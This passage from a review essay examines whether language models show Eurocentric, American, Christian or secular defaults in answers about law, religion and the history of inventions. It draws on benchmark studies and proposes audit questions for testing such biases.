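The audit covers only two languages, and its prompts are terse noun phrases that few people would type. Some also contain clues about place. The Chinese prompts use simplified characters, which are standard in mainland China but not in Taiwan or Hong Kong, so mainland law was a reasonable guess. Two of the English prompts spell "labor" the American way.

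One person coded nearly all the answers. A second coder relabelled 150 of them and agreed on 83.3% (kappa 0.78). The language effect had the same direction in all seven models under all three conditions, but its size is uncertain. With the one-answer instruction, switching from English to Chinese made American developers' models use China's law 57.9 percentage points more often (95% interval 20.4 to 84.6).

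### Other languages and real questions

A broader test suggests that American answers also turn up outside English. Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026), in *Location Not Found*, put 44 questions without a place, such as "What is the legal drinking age?", to 32 models in 12 languages. They measured the American default as

B_US = P_obs − P_exp

P_obs is the share of non-English answers that included the correct answer for the United States. P_exp is the share that would include it anyway because some countries have the same rule. For example, the drinking age in the data is 21 for both Indonesia and the United States. On average, P_obs was 50% and P_exp was 26%, a difference of 24 percentage points.

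Wang and Suresh found almost no American law in Chinese answers, which seems to conflict with this result, but the two studies count differently. Mor-Lan and colleagues counted an answer that gave the Korean rule and added the American one, whereas Wang and Suresh would have put it under "several". Such additions made up 17.5% of responses, while the American answer replaced the local one in only 6.5%.

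The American excess was only 5 points for the three questions that Mor-Lan and colleagues classed as "Law". This is weak evidence that law is an exception, because they classed many other legal questions, including those on the drinking age and parental leave, as "State and Country", where the excess was 30 points.

The results for French suggest a European default. France appeared more often than its share of the correct answers would predict, while Haiti, Mali and the Democratic Republic of Congo appeared less often. A user in Bamako who writes in French may therefore get the rules of the former colonial power. Population explains part of this pattern, since countries with more speakers of a language generally did better. In Spanish, Mexico and Argentina were over-represented along with Spain and the United States. Whether the default is European therefore depends on which country dominates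 the text in a given language.

Models assume an American setting less often when they answer real questions than when they answer terse prompts. *WildSEEK* (Ceron, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial models on English queries that people had put to chatbots. About 9% of the answers assumed an American setting when the query gave no sign of one, and about 13% did when the models could search the web. Most of the queries concerned health, money or personal matters, and only 247 of the 3,077 were about law. Many of the queries would have the same answer in any country, so the rate is probably higher for questions that depend on jurisdiction.

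### What models know about Islamic law

A model that picks the right legal tradition may still get its rules wrong. *IslamicLegalBench* (Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on Islamic law. A legal scholar drew 271 questions and answers from 38 legal texts, written over some 1,200 years by jurists of seven Sunni and Shi'i schools. The team turned these into 718 items in 13 tasks. An easy item might ask who wrote a book, a moderate one what conditions a named jurist set for a valid contract, and a hard one the reasoning behind a ruling. Another model, OpenAI's o3, compared the answers with the reference answers. Two experts also scored a sample of 140, agreeing with each other at a kappa of 0.73.

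GPT-5 did best, answering 67.7% of questions correctly when the prompt included worked examples, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was close behind with 65.6%. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, was last with 31.0%. Elmahjub and colleagues also counted answers that contained invented or false material. The rate was 19% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 21% for GPT-5 and 59% for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model.

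Models were better at explaining the reasons for legal rules than at stating the rules. GPT-5 gave the correct reason for a ruling in 78% of cases, but listed the conditions of a contract correctly in only 47%. A user could therefore receive a scholarly explanation of why a rule exists but an incorrect statement of the rule itself.

The overall scores give each task equal weight, although one task has 267 items and another has five. If every item counted equally, GPT-5 would score about 77%. That figure would overstate its ability, because the largest task only requires judging whether a named book discusses a named concept. Llama 3.1 8B got 98% on that task, so the right answer was probably almost always yes.

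Fifty-one of the items contained a false premise. One concerned *salam*, a contract in which the buyer pays now for goods to be delivered later. The eighth-century jurist Abu Hanifa required the parties to specify six things, but when Llama 4 Maverick was asked to list the eight things he required, it supplied eight.

| Model | False premises accepted, out of 51 |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 |
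| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 |
| GPT-5 | 9 |
| Grok-4 | 13 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 21 |
| Qwen3 235B | 24 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 31 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 44 |

These results come from prompts with worked examples, which made the models slightly more likely on average to accept false premises. Models that accepted more false premises also had lower overall scores, with a correlation of −0.87. Part of that correlation arises because the 51 items count towards the overall score. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier.

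### Ignorance and low esteem

A low score on *IslamicLegalBench* shows that a model answers questions about Islamic law poorly. The benchmark doesn't test whether the model treats Islamic law as less civilised. It also has no matching questions about English or Roman law, so it can't show whether models do better on Western law. Models have also performed poorly on American law. In an earlier study that Elmahjub and colleagues cite, GPT-4 answered 49% of legal research queries accurately and gave false or invented material in 43%.

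Language models also make many errors about legal systems with European roots. Colombia has a continental European civil-law system, yet *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that only about half of the legal norms that models cited were correct. German and Japanese law strongly influenced Taiwan's. In *TW-LegalBench*, Chen, Yeh and colleagues (2026) report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 81% of Taiwanese multiple-choice questions correctly, but only 5.7% of the provisions it cited in criminal cases were correct, and 24% did not exist.

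Ignorance can still produce an answer that ranks one tradition below another. Suppose a student asks a model to compare contract law in medieval Cairo and Bologna. If the model can name Bologna's jurists and doctrines but offers only generalities about Cairo, the student will reasonably conclude that Cairo had less law, even though every sentence in the answer might be true. *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (2026), a paper on how language technology leaves out people and ideas, argues that claims about what does or does not exist often help to justify unjust social arrangements. European lawyers, for example, helped to justify taking some peoples' land by claiming that those peoples had no law.

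A question with a false premise can lead a model more directly to a Eurocentric answer. A user might ask, "Why did Islamic law never develop rules for contracts?" Abu Hanifa's six requirements for *salam* are enough to refute the premise. A model that accepts it has to explain the supposed absence, and the explanations in its training data may well be nineteenth-century ones about stagnation or fatalism. This mechanism is plausible, but the benchmark does not test it, because its false premises concern authors, dates, schools and lists of conditions.

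An auditor could test whether the model lacks information about Cairo's law or undervalues it by asking for the comparison twice, the second time with a good summary of both legal systems in the prompt. If the model then stops calling Cairo's law rudimentary, the problem was mainly a lack of information. If it still calls the law rudimentary because Cairo had no Roman-style code, it is using a European institution as the standard.

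### Which legal systems researchers test

Chen and colleagues say that most legal benchmarks use material from English-speaking, common-law jurisdictions, where courts rely heavily on earlier cases. They name prominent examples but do not count how many benchmarks fit this description. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models across academic disciplines, describes a set of legal benchmarks covering English and Chinese legal systems and both common and civil law. The survey *Computational Law* (2025) lists further tests on Arabic legal documents, Indian law in nine Indian languages, and Japanese and Canadian law.

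The slant is therefore towards the English-speaking world more than towards Europe, and civil law, the tradition of continental Europe, gets less coverage than its importance justifies. Chen and colleagues point out that the two traditions require different skills, because a civil-law judge starts from the exact words of a statute, while common-law tests emphasise comparing cases. A model could do well on the standard benchmarks and still reason badly about law in Taipei or Paris.

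There is very little evidence on how models answer questions about customary law, which arises from a community's accepted practice, and apparently none on how they describe the Indigenous legal systems of the Americas or Australia. The closest test is MizanQA, a set of about 1,700 multiple-choice questions on Moroccan law. Elmahjub and colleagues describe Moroccan law as a mixture of Islamic, civil and customary elements.

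*Can AI think like a lawyer?* (2025) tested five models on South African law with three scenarios, about harm done by an animal, managing another person's affairs without being asked, and wrongful damage. All three rely on legal actions inherited from Roman law. But *Custom versus Customary Law* notes that several provisions of South Africa's constitution also recognise customary law. The study's choice of private-law topics was legitimate, but good results on them would not show whether a model knows the rest of the country's law.

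Part of the gap comes from colonial rule. France introduced the *indigénat*, a separate legal regime for colonial subjects, in Algeria in 1881, extended it across its colonies and kept it until 1946. According to Nicolini's *African Legal Traditions* (2019), the regime neither recognised indigenous legal systems nor collected customary law. A model trained on written text will have fewer sources on such systems, and its answers may wrongly imply that societies without written legal records had no law.

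An auditor could start by asking a model, "What makes a marriage valid in South Africa?" A 1998 statute recognises customary marriages, including those of a man with more than one wife. An answer that describes only civil marriage therefore omits law that is in force. An answer that mentions customary marriage as a tradition rather than as law makes a subtler error, because it treats legislation and registries as the sign of real law. Since the question names the country, neither error can be explained as a wrong guess about location.

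### A test item on "civilized nations"

Article 38 of the Statute of the International Court of Justice still refers to "civilized nations", which makes it a natural test. An auditor could ask a model, "What does 'civilized nations' mean in Article 38(1)(c)?" and have readers score each of these points separately.

| Point | Good answer | Poor answer |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Quotes the phrase and says that it is still in the Statute | Says that states have removed it, or avoids quoting it |
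| Meaning today | Says that lawyers now take it to include all states | Says that it means states with "advanced" or "developed" legal systems |
| History | Explains that European lawyers once used such language to exclude much of Asia and Africa | Presents the phrase as neutral, or repeats the old ranking in the narrator's voice |
| Examples | Draws legal principles from several traditions | Uses only Roman maxims and Western codes |

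The fourth point is the weakest sign of Eurocentrism, because Roman maxims are also the usual textbook examples. Readers should penalise a model for saying that the International Law Commission's 2026 decision to use "community of nations" changed the Statute, but not for missing the decision if the model's training ended earlier.

A second version should contain a false premise, such as "Which countries do not qualify as civilized nations under Article 38?" A good answer would be that the article no longer divides states this way, while a poor one would name countries or list the institutions a country would need to qualify.

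The item also avoids a common translation problem, because the Statute has equally authoritative texts in Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish, and an auditor can quote the official phrase in each language. However, critics have attacked the phrase for decades, so a model may have learned the standard criticism without applying it anywhere else. The auditor should therefore compare the results with answers to less familiar questions, such as the one about South African marriage.

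## Testing answers about religion

The religious marker of civilisation can be Christian or secular. A language model could have learned a Christian default, which treats Christianity as the normal or best religion, or a secular default, which treats non-religious reasoning as the normal way to think and religion as a departure from it.

Both defaults put Islam and African religions below a European norm, so a disparaging answer about either religious group cannot show which default produced it. Gemini's contrast between Islam and France's "civilizing mission" is consistent with both defaults. The defaults differ in how they lead a model to treat Christians and atheists, but several of the best-known tests left out atheists.

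### Staged debates

In 2024 Demidova and colleagues had models including GPT-3.5 and Gemini write debates between Christians, Hindus, Muslims and Jews. *When Personalization Becomes Bias* (Khan, Umer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Christians won disproportionately often whether the prompt was in English, Arabic or Russian. The prompts required one side to win, so even a model with no preference had to pick a winner. The debates also included no atheists, who might have beaten the Christians.

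Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on newer models. In the closest follow-up, *With a Grain of SALT*, Arif, Khan and colleagues (2024) added atheists to the groups compared. They had four small Llama and Gemma models write debates on everyday topics, such as whether schools should allow smartphones, and a model then picked the winner. They also collected career advice, CVs and solutions to personal problems written for members of each group. DeepSeek-R1 compared these in pairs after removing any mention of religion.

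Arif and colleagues report that the models consistently favoured some groups over others across gender, religion and race. For religion, the comparison itself may have disadvantaged believers. If the advice for a Muslim engineer covered prayer times as well as engineering, and the advice for an atheist covered only engineering, removing the religious passages would leave the Muslim engineer with less advice.

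*Surfacing Subtle Stereotypes* (Saeed, Abdul-Mageed and Shehata, 2025) used debates to test which people a model casts as modern. Each debate had a reforming "modern-region expert" and a conservative "stereotyped-region expert". The model filled the two roles from a shuffled list of Westerners, Arabs, South Asians, Indians and Africans. Four models wrote 100,800 debates in seven languages. The table gives the results for English debates about religion.

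| Model | Arabs in the "stereotyped" role | Westerners in the "modern" role |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97.7% | 99.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 96.9% | 92.3% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 97.2% |

These percentages overstate the models' bias. The prompt asked for a "stereotyped" group, so a model that could identify common stereotypes but didn't otherwise reproduce them would have given the same answer. Saeed and colleagues reply that a model with no preference would choose each group about 20% of the time, but a model that correctly identified the stereotype would not produce 20% either, even if it showed no bias elsewhere. The debates are better evidence of bias, because the models wrote detailed and demeaning speeches for the Arab expert.

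The groups are defined by region rather than religion, so the results do not show whether Westerners counted as modern because they were Christian or secular. Which group was stereotyped also depended on the language. In Hindi, Llama 3 gave Indians the stereotyped role in 62.1% of the debates about religion.

### Muslims and violence

In the best-known early finding about religion in language models, Abid and colleagues reported in 2021 that 66% of GPT-3's completions of a prompt about Muslims mentioned violence, compared with 5% to 15% for Christians, Jews, Buddhists and others. *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (Israelsen, Carty and colleagues, 2026) cites later research showing that common Muslim names could still bring out the association with violence in models that developers had fine-tuned to correct openly biased answers.

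It also persisted in role play. In the English debates on terrorism that Saeed and colleagues collected, the four models gave Arabs the stereotyped role 89.3% to 99.5% of the time. The same objection to the word "stereotyped" applies, and many Arabs are not Muslims.

Newer models do not show the same hostility when giving advice. Israelsen and colleagues asked 20 models about converting to or from Sunni and Shiite Islam, and on average the answers supported joining about as much as leaving. The association with violence therefore seems to appear mainly when models are prompted to write fiction or opposing roles. However, the advice test scored only encouragement and discouragement, so it could have missed associations with violence.

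### Advice on changing religion

The same conversion study is the best test of the two defaults because it includes three Christian groups, atheists and agnostics. In each prompt, a user who had belonged to one group all their life felt "drawn toward" another and asked for the model's thoughts. The 14 groups allow 182 such moves (14 × 13), and each of 20 models answered every prompt once. GPT-5.4 scored the 3,640 answers from 1 (strongly discourages the change) to 7 (strongly encourages it). Its scores agreed well with those of six people on a sample of 28 answers.

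For each group, the researchers calculated

Δ = J − L

where J is the average score for joining the group and L the average score for leaving it. A positive Δ means that the models favoured the group as a destination.

Catholics, Bahá'ís and Sikhs had the highest values, and Jehovah's Witnesses, atheists and agnostics the lowest. The odds of a model supporting someone who wanted to leave atheism were about twice the odds for someone leaving Catholicism. This counts against a secular default. The results don't fit a general preference for Christianity either, since two of the three religions with the highest values began in Iran and Punjab, and Jehovah's Witnesses, who consider themselves Christians, came last.

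The averages also hide large disagreements between models. Grok 4.20 favoured atheism and agnosticism, while DeepSeek Chat v3.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro disfavoured them about as strongly. Catholicism was the only group favoured by all six of the models that were examined most closely. For nine of the 14 groups, fewer than three-quarters of the models showed a preference in the same direction.

Some of the asymmetries have ordinary explanations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 warned a Jewish user that former Jehovah's Witnesses report that leaving is psychologically very hard, which is relevant whatever one thinks of the doctrine. Atheism is easier to leave because no congregation will shun those who do. The models encouraged people both to join and to leave atheism and agnosticism. That could mean they treat non-belief as a neutral starting point rather than as another commitment, which would be a mild secular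 default, but the scores alone are not enough to establish this.

Models lean towards Christianity more clearly when asked to portray a person. *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that four models portrayed people mostly as Christian or unaffiliated, and seldom as Muslim, Hindu or Jewish. Christians and the unaffiliated are the two largest categories in the United States, so this default is as much American as Christian. It also changes with the setting. Khan, Umer and colleagues cite earlier research in which models overrepresented Hindus in Indian life stories.

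### How often religion comes up

Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026), in *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, tested for "omissive bias", a model's systematic failure to raise a perspective that would be relevant. Their benchmark has 150 questions that never mention religion, such as "How to practice forgiveness?" and "How can I save my marriage from infidelity?" They put each question once, with no other instructions, to 27 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3. Gemini 3.1 Pro also graded all the answers, giving full marks for any mention of a religious idea, practice or leader, even a single item in a list.

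Religion appeared in about 8% of the answers. Grok 4.20 mentioned it noticeably more often than the other models, most of which mentioned it in close to 10% of their answers.

The researchers asked 1,125 Americans to rate 343 candidate questions by how likely an answer in an ordinary conversation would be to refer to religion, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely yes"). The average was around 3 ("maybe"). Wingate and colleagues then kept the 150 questions on which people and models differed most. The 8% therefore comes from questions chosen partly because models had not mentioned religion, and the rate for all 343 is probably higher.

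Most of the benchmark's questions came from real conversations with ChatGPT, and the models that filtered them had instructions to keep a question only if a good answer would probably be incomplete without religion or spirituality. Whether good answers need either is the point in dispute, so the benchmark cannot be used to prove that they do. The survey introduced its items as "ethical, moral or religious questions", which may also have led respondents to expect religion in the answers.

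Across the full set of 343, the correlation between how strongly people expected religion in an answer and how much models included it was only 0.257. Models rarely mention religion, and they do a poor job of mentioning it where people would most expect it.

Wingate and colleagues also conclude that models treat religion as a subject for philosophy, raising it for questions about death or truth but not for grief or marriage. But one part of their article lists grief and happiness among the themes where religion appeared most, and another lists them among those where it appeared least.

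### When silence is a bias

The survey is a weak standard for judging the 8%. Expecting religion in an answer is different from wanting it there, and respondents who were more religious expected more of it. A survey in Sweden or Nigeria would probably have given a different standard.

One of the researchers' own examples suggests when a model should leave religion out of an answer. Asked how old the universe is, GPT-5.4 gave the figure of 13.8 billion years and the measurements behind it. Wingate and colleagues count the absence of creation narratives as an omission. But the model was right to leave them out, because the user asked for a number and religious traditions do not offer a competing measurement that a model should report as equally well supported.

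Another user asked what to do about the many mistakes they had made in the past year. GPT-5.4 suggested sorting the mistakes, apologising where possible and, in serious cases, talking to "a therapist, counselor, spiritual advisor, or trusted mentor". The researchers object that the answer left out confession, repentance and absolution. But the model did not know what the user believed, and absolution means little to a Buddhist or an atheist, so a short offer of spiritual advice seems about right. The answer scored zero even though the rubric gives full marks for mentioning a religious leader, so the scoring may miss some brief references.

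The case for bias is stronger when a model suggests secular help unprompted but leaves out the religious equivalent. In informal trials before the study, Wingate and colleagues noticed that models often suggested talking to a friend, teacher or coach but rarely to a priest or imam, and suggested meditation but not prayer. A list of people for a bereaved user to talk to should include clergy, because many bereaved people turn to them. Including clergy does not require assuming that the user is religious.

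Even this kind of omission is not Eurocentric by itself, since an answer that never mentions religion does not rank one society above another. It becomes Eurocentric when the model presents the secular course as what a rational or modern person would do, but the benchmark does not score that. The benchmark also cannot detect a Christian default, because it would give full marks to a model that recommended a pastor to every user in Cairo and Delhi.

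The researchers belong to a consortium of faith-based universities, and 26 of the 150 questions came from Latter-day Saint materials. They say they want models to represent religion better and do not claim to have found hostility to it.

### When the prompt names a religion

Khan, Umer and colleagues found the opposite problem in financial advice. They had ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok play an adviser talking to a client about buying global stocks, a house or life insurance. Each was Christian, Muslim, Hindu or of no stated religion, which made 16 pairings of adviser and client. Across 432 outputs, only 12% to 18% were free of religious bias, depending on the model and the decision.

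"Bias" here means religious framing in the wording. The study did not test whether the financial recommendation changed. When adviser and client shared a religion, the models almost always brought it into the advice. Non-religious clients often got advice framed in terms of the adviser's faith. Advice about life insurance contained more religious language than advice about stocks, and Gemini used more of it than Grok.

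Some of this religious framing could help a client. A Muslim who avoids interest needs to know whether a mortgage involves it, although models are unreliable on the rules of Islamic contracts. Appeals to an adviser's Christianity are much harder to defend when the client has mentioned no religion. The prompts also encouraged religious framing, since anyone told that a Hindu adviser is meeting a Hindu client would reasonably assume that their religion matters.

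Wingate and colleagues would give most of these outputs the top score, while Khan, Umer and colleagues count them as biased. The two studies used different tasks, so their numbers cannot be compared directly, but together they suggest that models treat religion as a trait of particular people. Models seldom offer religion as a source of reasons when they have no information about the user, but use it heavily once a prompt labels someone as religious.

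### God, science and village spirits

*Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (Guan, 2026) provides more direct evidence of a secular default. Guan asked six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, how confident they were in various claims. When the models answered as themselves, their average confidence on a seven-point scale was between 2.10 and 3.38 for religious beliefs and between 5.48 and 6.07 for scientific ones. When they answered as individual participants in an earlier survey, most of whom were American Christians, their average confidence in religious beliefs rose to between 5.08 and 5.49.

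Guan also invented a farming village called Harrow, where people explain local events by natural causes or by spirits. They might attribute a summer fever to goat pens or to the spirits of a burial ground. The table compares the models' ratings of how likely different claims were to be true, from 0 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true), when nobody in the village endorsed them.

| Type of claim | Lowest and highest model average |
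|---|---|
| Scientific, such as "The moon causes tides" | 77 to 89 |
| Religious, such as "God answers prayer" | 27 to 45 |
| Spirits causing events in Harrow | 0 to 7 |

The claims about God and the spirit are not well matched, although their ratings seem to follow the old order of science first, monotheism second and local spirits last. "God answers prayer" is general, while the claim that a spirit cracked the mill wall is specific and competes with an obvious natural explanation. A fairer test would include the claim that God cracked the wall. Doubting either claim is reasonable, and a low rating for a claim's truth does not show that a model rates the people who believe it lower.

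A second experiment in Harrow addresses that question more directly. Two villagers forecast the river's level for 20 weeks, and one was right 18 times while the other was right 10 times. Guan measured how much more credence the models gave a claim when it came from the better forecaster. When this forecaster said that he read a marked post in the water, DeepSeek-V3 gave his claims about natural causes an extra 23.2 points. When he said that a river spirit guided him, the advantage fell to 5.2 points, although his record was identical. His advantage shrank in all six models, by roughly 5 to 18 points.

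Some caution about Harrow's method is sensible, because using a measuring post is better evidence that he understands natural causes than receiving a message from a spirit. Guan tested this by having him credit an "intuitive sense" of the river instead of the spirit. For two models, crediting intuition reduced his credibility about as much as crediting the spirit. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3, crediting the spirit reduced it more, so these models penalised the spiritual explanation itself. Someone with accurate knowledge of a river could similarly lose credibility for describing it in religious terms. But Harrow is fictional, and the test used only eight pairs of explanations and no real religion.

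Guan also gave the models vague New Age statements attributed to either a physicist or a spiritual leader. People in an earlier study of 24 countries had found the physicist more credible, but the models mostly favoured the spiritual leader, so they did not simply defer to science. They seem to treat religious speakers as credible only on religious subjects, which is close to the secular arrangement that keeps religion apart from public knowledge.

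### African, Indigenous and Asian religions

No published study seems to have tested whether models call African traditional religions folklore or superstition. Israelsen and colleagues left tribal and folk religions for future research, and most other tests cover only a few large religions.

*Detecting Religious Language in Climate Discourse* (2025) provides limited evidence on whether models recognise Indigenous religious language. It compared how GPT and Llama labelled 52 sentences containing "sacred earth" from the websites of environmental groups. GPT labelled 11.5% of them as religious and Llama 75%. The pattern reversed for a sentence about *ubuntu*, an African idea that scholars variously describe as an ethic, a philosophy or a worldview. GPT called it religious, and Llama called it a cultural concept. Neither label is derogatory, and the boundary between religion and culture is disputed,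 but a model that identifies religion only where there is a church and a creed will miss much of what people elsewhere hold sacred.

Evidence on Asian religions is mixed. According to Wingate and colleagues, *Divine LLaMAs* (2024) found that older Llama and Mistral models stereotyped Eastern religions. In the conversion study, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured Buddhism, while GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 disfavoured it. Two Chinese models also disfavoured it, despite Buddhism's long history in China.

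An auditor could use matched questions to test whether a model applies the label "superstition" consistently across religions. For example, the auditor could ask "Is it superstitious to consult an Ifá diviner?", about a Yoruba practice from West Africa, and "Is it superstitious to ask Saint Anthony to find lost keys?" Answering yes to both would be consistent, as would explaining both respectfully. Calling the first a superstition and the second a devotion would be a warning sign. The auditor should also ask about a secular habit, such as avoiding the number 13, to check whether the model uses the label only for religious practices.

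### Which default fits which questions

The evidence favours the view that models default to secular answers on questions about what is true and what a person should do. Models rate religious claims well below scientific ones when answering as themselves, and they seldom mention religion in everyday advice unless the prompt mentions it. The evidence on advice is weaker than it looks from the 8% figure, because of how the researchers chose the questions.

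The Christian default fits how models answer when they have to pick or invent a person. Christians won the 2024 debates, and models tend to portray people as either Christian or unaffiliated. These results come from older models and partly reflect the US population. Neither a Christian nor a secular default explains the models' advice on changing religion, since they favoured Catholics and Sikhs over atheists and disagreed about most other groups.

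The question closest to civilisation is which peoples are modern. The debates suggest a Western default on this question, but they cannot show whether that default is Christian or secular.

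## Testing answers about technology and world history

Nineteenth-century Europeans often judged other peoples by their machines. A language model could repeat that judgement explicitly, by calling a society backward because it had no steam engines, or implicitly, by crediting Europeans with inventions that others also claim. No published audit seems to cover the explicit form. A large audit covers credit for inventions, and several smaller studies look at which parts of world history models can answer questions about correctly, which parts their answers include, and whose account of a conflict their answers favour.

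### Credit for disputed inventions

In June 2026, *Same question, different history* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues) tested models on 21 inventions and discoveries that more than one country claims, such as the aeroplane, radio, insulin and printing with movable type.

1. For each dispute they wrote an open question ("Who invented X?") and questions naming two rivals ("Who invented X, A or B?"), with every pair in both orders. In twelve languages this made 1,380 prompts.
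2. They put each prompt five times to eleven models: five from Chinese developers, five from American ones and one from the French company Mistral. This produced 75,896 usable answers.
3. Another model read each answer and recorded which claimants it named. It also recorded whether the answer treated the credit as open, named a main inventor alongside a rival, or gave one name as settled fact, which the study calls erasure.
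4. For each claimant, they compared answers in the main language of the claimant's country with answers in the other eleven languages.

The models treated the credit as disputed in 60.5% of answers, named a main inventor alongside a rival in 34.9%, and gave one inventor as settled fact in 4.6%. The last figure understates this kind of erasure because only 21 of the 115 questions in each language were open-ended, while the rest supplied two names. The erasure rate was 3.1% when the question named rivals and 11.2% when it did not. The higher rate is closer to what a student who types "Who invented the aeroplane?" would encounter.

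The language of the question changed which claimants appeared.

| Claimant | Invention | Matching language | Named in that language | Named in the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander Popov | Radio | Russian | 85% | 48% |
| Bi Sheng | Movable type | Chinese | 98% | 79% |
| Alberto Santos-Dumont | Aeroplane | Portuguese | 81% | 66% |
| Johannes Gutenberg | Movable type | German | 81% | 76% |
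| Nicolae Paulescu | Insulin | Romanian | 68% | 69% |
| Guglielmo Marconi | Radio | Italian | 100% | 98% |
| Wright brothers | Aeroplane | English | 99% | 98% |
| Alexander Graham Bell | Telephone | English | 100% | 100% |
| Isaac Newton | Calculus | English | 100% | 100% |

The models named Popov 37 percentage points more often in Russian. They named Bi Sheng, who printed with movable type in China four centuries before Gutenberg, 19 points more often in Chinese. The rates for the last four claimants in the table could hardly rise, since the models already named them in nearly every answer.

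Guey and colleagues summarise the effect across 49 claimants as an odds ratio of 1.80, with a 95% interval from 1.33 to 2.43. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

odds = p / (1 − p)

After adjustment for the length of the answer, the form of the question and the claimant's prominence, asking in the matching language multiplied the odds of naming a claimant by 1.80. This raised the share of answers naming the claimant by an average of 6.3 percentage points across the whole sample. Odds are the number of answers that name the claimant divided by the number that don't, so the same ratio produces a smaller percentage-point increase for claimants who are already named in nearly every answer. It would raise a claimant's share from 50% to 64%, but only from 98% to about 98.9%.

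Magnetic resonance imaging served as a control because its three claimants all have English as their matching language. The researchers expected no language effect, but two of the three gained 4 points in English. Gaps of that size elsewhere in the study could therefore have little to do with national memory, although those for Popov and Bi Sheng are much too large to explain this way. Not every lesser-known claimant did better in the matching language. Paulescu gained nothing in Romanian, and Carl Wilhelm Scheele, who discovered oxygen independently of Joseph Priestley, gained nothing in Swedish.

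### Unequal visibility

The audit shows that some inventors are mentioned in every language and others mainly in their own. Answers to questions about radio in Russian usually mention both Marconi and Popov, while answers in other languages mention Popov about half the time. Users are not told that the answer depends on the language. Dipesh Chakrabarty saw a similar asymmetry between historians of India and historians of Europe.

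In this case, though, many of the people left out are European. Erasure was most common for insulin (23.6%), the liquid-fuel rocket (16.2%) and the aeroplane (10.0%). Nearly every answer to those questions named Frederick Banting, a Canadian, or the Americans Robert Goddard and the Wright brothers, respectively. The rivals they could displace included Paulescu, a Romanian, the Russian Konstantin Tsiolkovsky and the German-speaking Hermann Oberth. This North American default works against Europeans as well as against Santos-Dumont, a Brazilian. The periodic table came fourth, at 9.0%. The models always named Dmitri Mendeleev and sometimes left out the German chemist Lothar Meyer, so a dominant claimant does not have to come from an English-speaking country.

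The questions about printing are the best test of a preference for Europe, and the models did not show one. When asked in languages other than the claimants' own, they named Bi Sheng in 79% of answers and Gutenberg in 76%. Most of these questions named two of the three claimants, which brings the two figures closer, but a model that treated printing as a European achievement should still name Gutenberg more often than Bi Sheng.

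The audit is a limited test of Eurocentrism because most of its disputes are between Europeans and North Americans over technology of the last three centuries. Only the dispute over printing has East Asian claimants. The Indian physicist Jagadish Chandra Bose has a claim to radio, and the models named him in 36% of Hindi answers and 29% of answers in other languages. The audit does not test credit for paper, gunpowder or the numeral zero.

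An auditor who asks "Who invented X?" also assumes that an invention belongs to a named person. That assumption suits an age of patents better than crafts that workshops developed over generations. Korea claims the invention of movable type, for example, but Koreans commemorate the *Jikji*, a printed book, and Cheongju, the city where it was made, more than Choe Yun-ui, the official whose name the researchers had to use. Asking "Where did people first print with movable type?" might produce different results.

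Claimants gained more in their own language if their country commemorated them with holidays, stamps, museums and the like. But the study counted no such commemoration for Choe or for the Swiss clockmaker Jost Bürgi, who has a claim to logarithms, and they still gained 11 and 9 points. The length of a claimant's Wikipedia article in each language explained very little of the effect of language. The developer's country doesn't explain erasure well either. Erasure was most common in the American model Grok 4.3 (11.5%) and the Chinese model Qwen3.6 Plus (10.3%), and least common in GLM-5.1 (0.7%), which is also Chinese.

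### Why 97% agreement gave a kappa of 0.60

The figures for erasure are less certain than those for naming. Two models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, shared the coding, and both read the answers from the other nine models. They agreed on whether an answer named a given claimant 98.4% of the time, with a kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, of 0.95. They agreed on whether an answer erased all rivals 97.0% of the time, but with a kappa of only 0.60.

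The gap arises because erasure is rare. Two coders who each marked about 4% of answers at random would agree on roughly 92.5% of them, which gives

κ = (0.970 − 0.925) / (1 − 0.925) = 0.60

The modest kappa reflects both the rarity of erasure and disagreement between the coders, though Guey and colleagues attribute it only to rarity. Their figures imply that when at least one coder found erasure, the other agreed only about 45% of the time. Both coders could easily recognise an answer that discussed several inventors, but they often differed over the few answers that might have left a rival out. No human has yet checked a sample of the coding. The finding that erasure is uncommon is reliable, but small differences in its frequency between models or inventions are not.

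### What models know about each region

A model that knows more about European history than about other regions' history will tend to use European examples. *Large Language Models' Expert-level Global History Knowledge Benchmark (HiST-LLM)* (Hauser, Kondor and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models know more about Europe. It drew on Seshat, a databank that records features of some 600 past societies, from the Neolithic to the Industrial Revolution. Each question asked whether a society had a certain feature, such as writing, in a given period. The model chose between "present", "absent", "inferred present" and "inferred absent", where "inferred" means the evidence is indirect.

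Since "present" was the correct answer for 47% of the data, the researchers calculated accuracy separately for each of the four possible answers and averaged the results. Under this measure, called balanced accuracy, a model that always answered "present" would score 25%, the same as random guessing. The best of the seven models, GPT-4 Turbo, scored 46.0%, and the worst, Llama 3.1 8B, scored 33.6%.

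| Region | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latin America | 49.2% | 49.4% | 43.3% | 39.2% |
| Central and Southern Asia | 46.7% | 45.3% | 41.5% | 40.6% |
| North America | 46.3% | 45.2% | 43.4% | 40.9% |
| North Africa and Western Asia | 46.1% | 43.8% | 40.4% | 38.6% |
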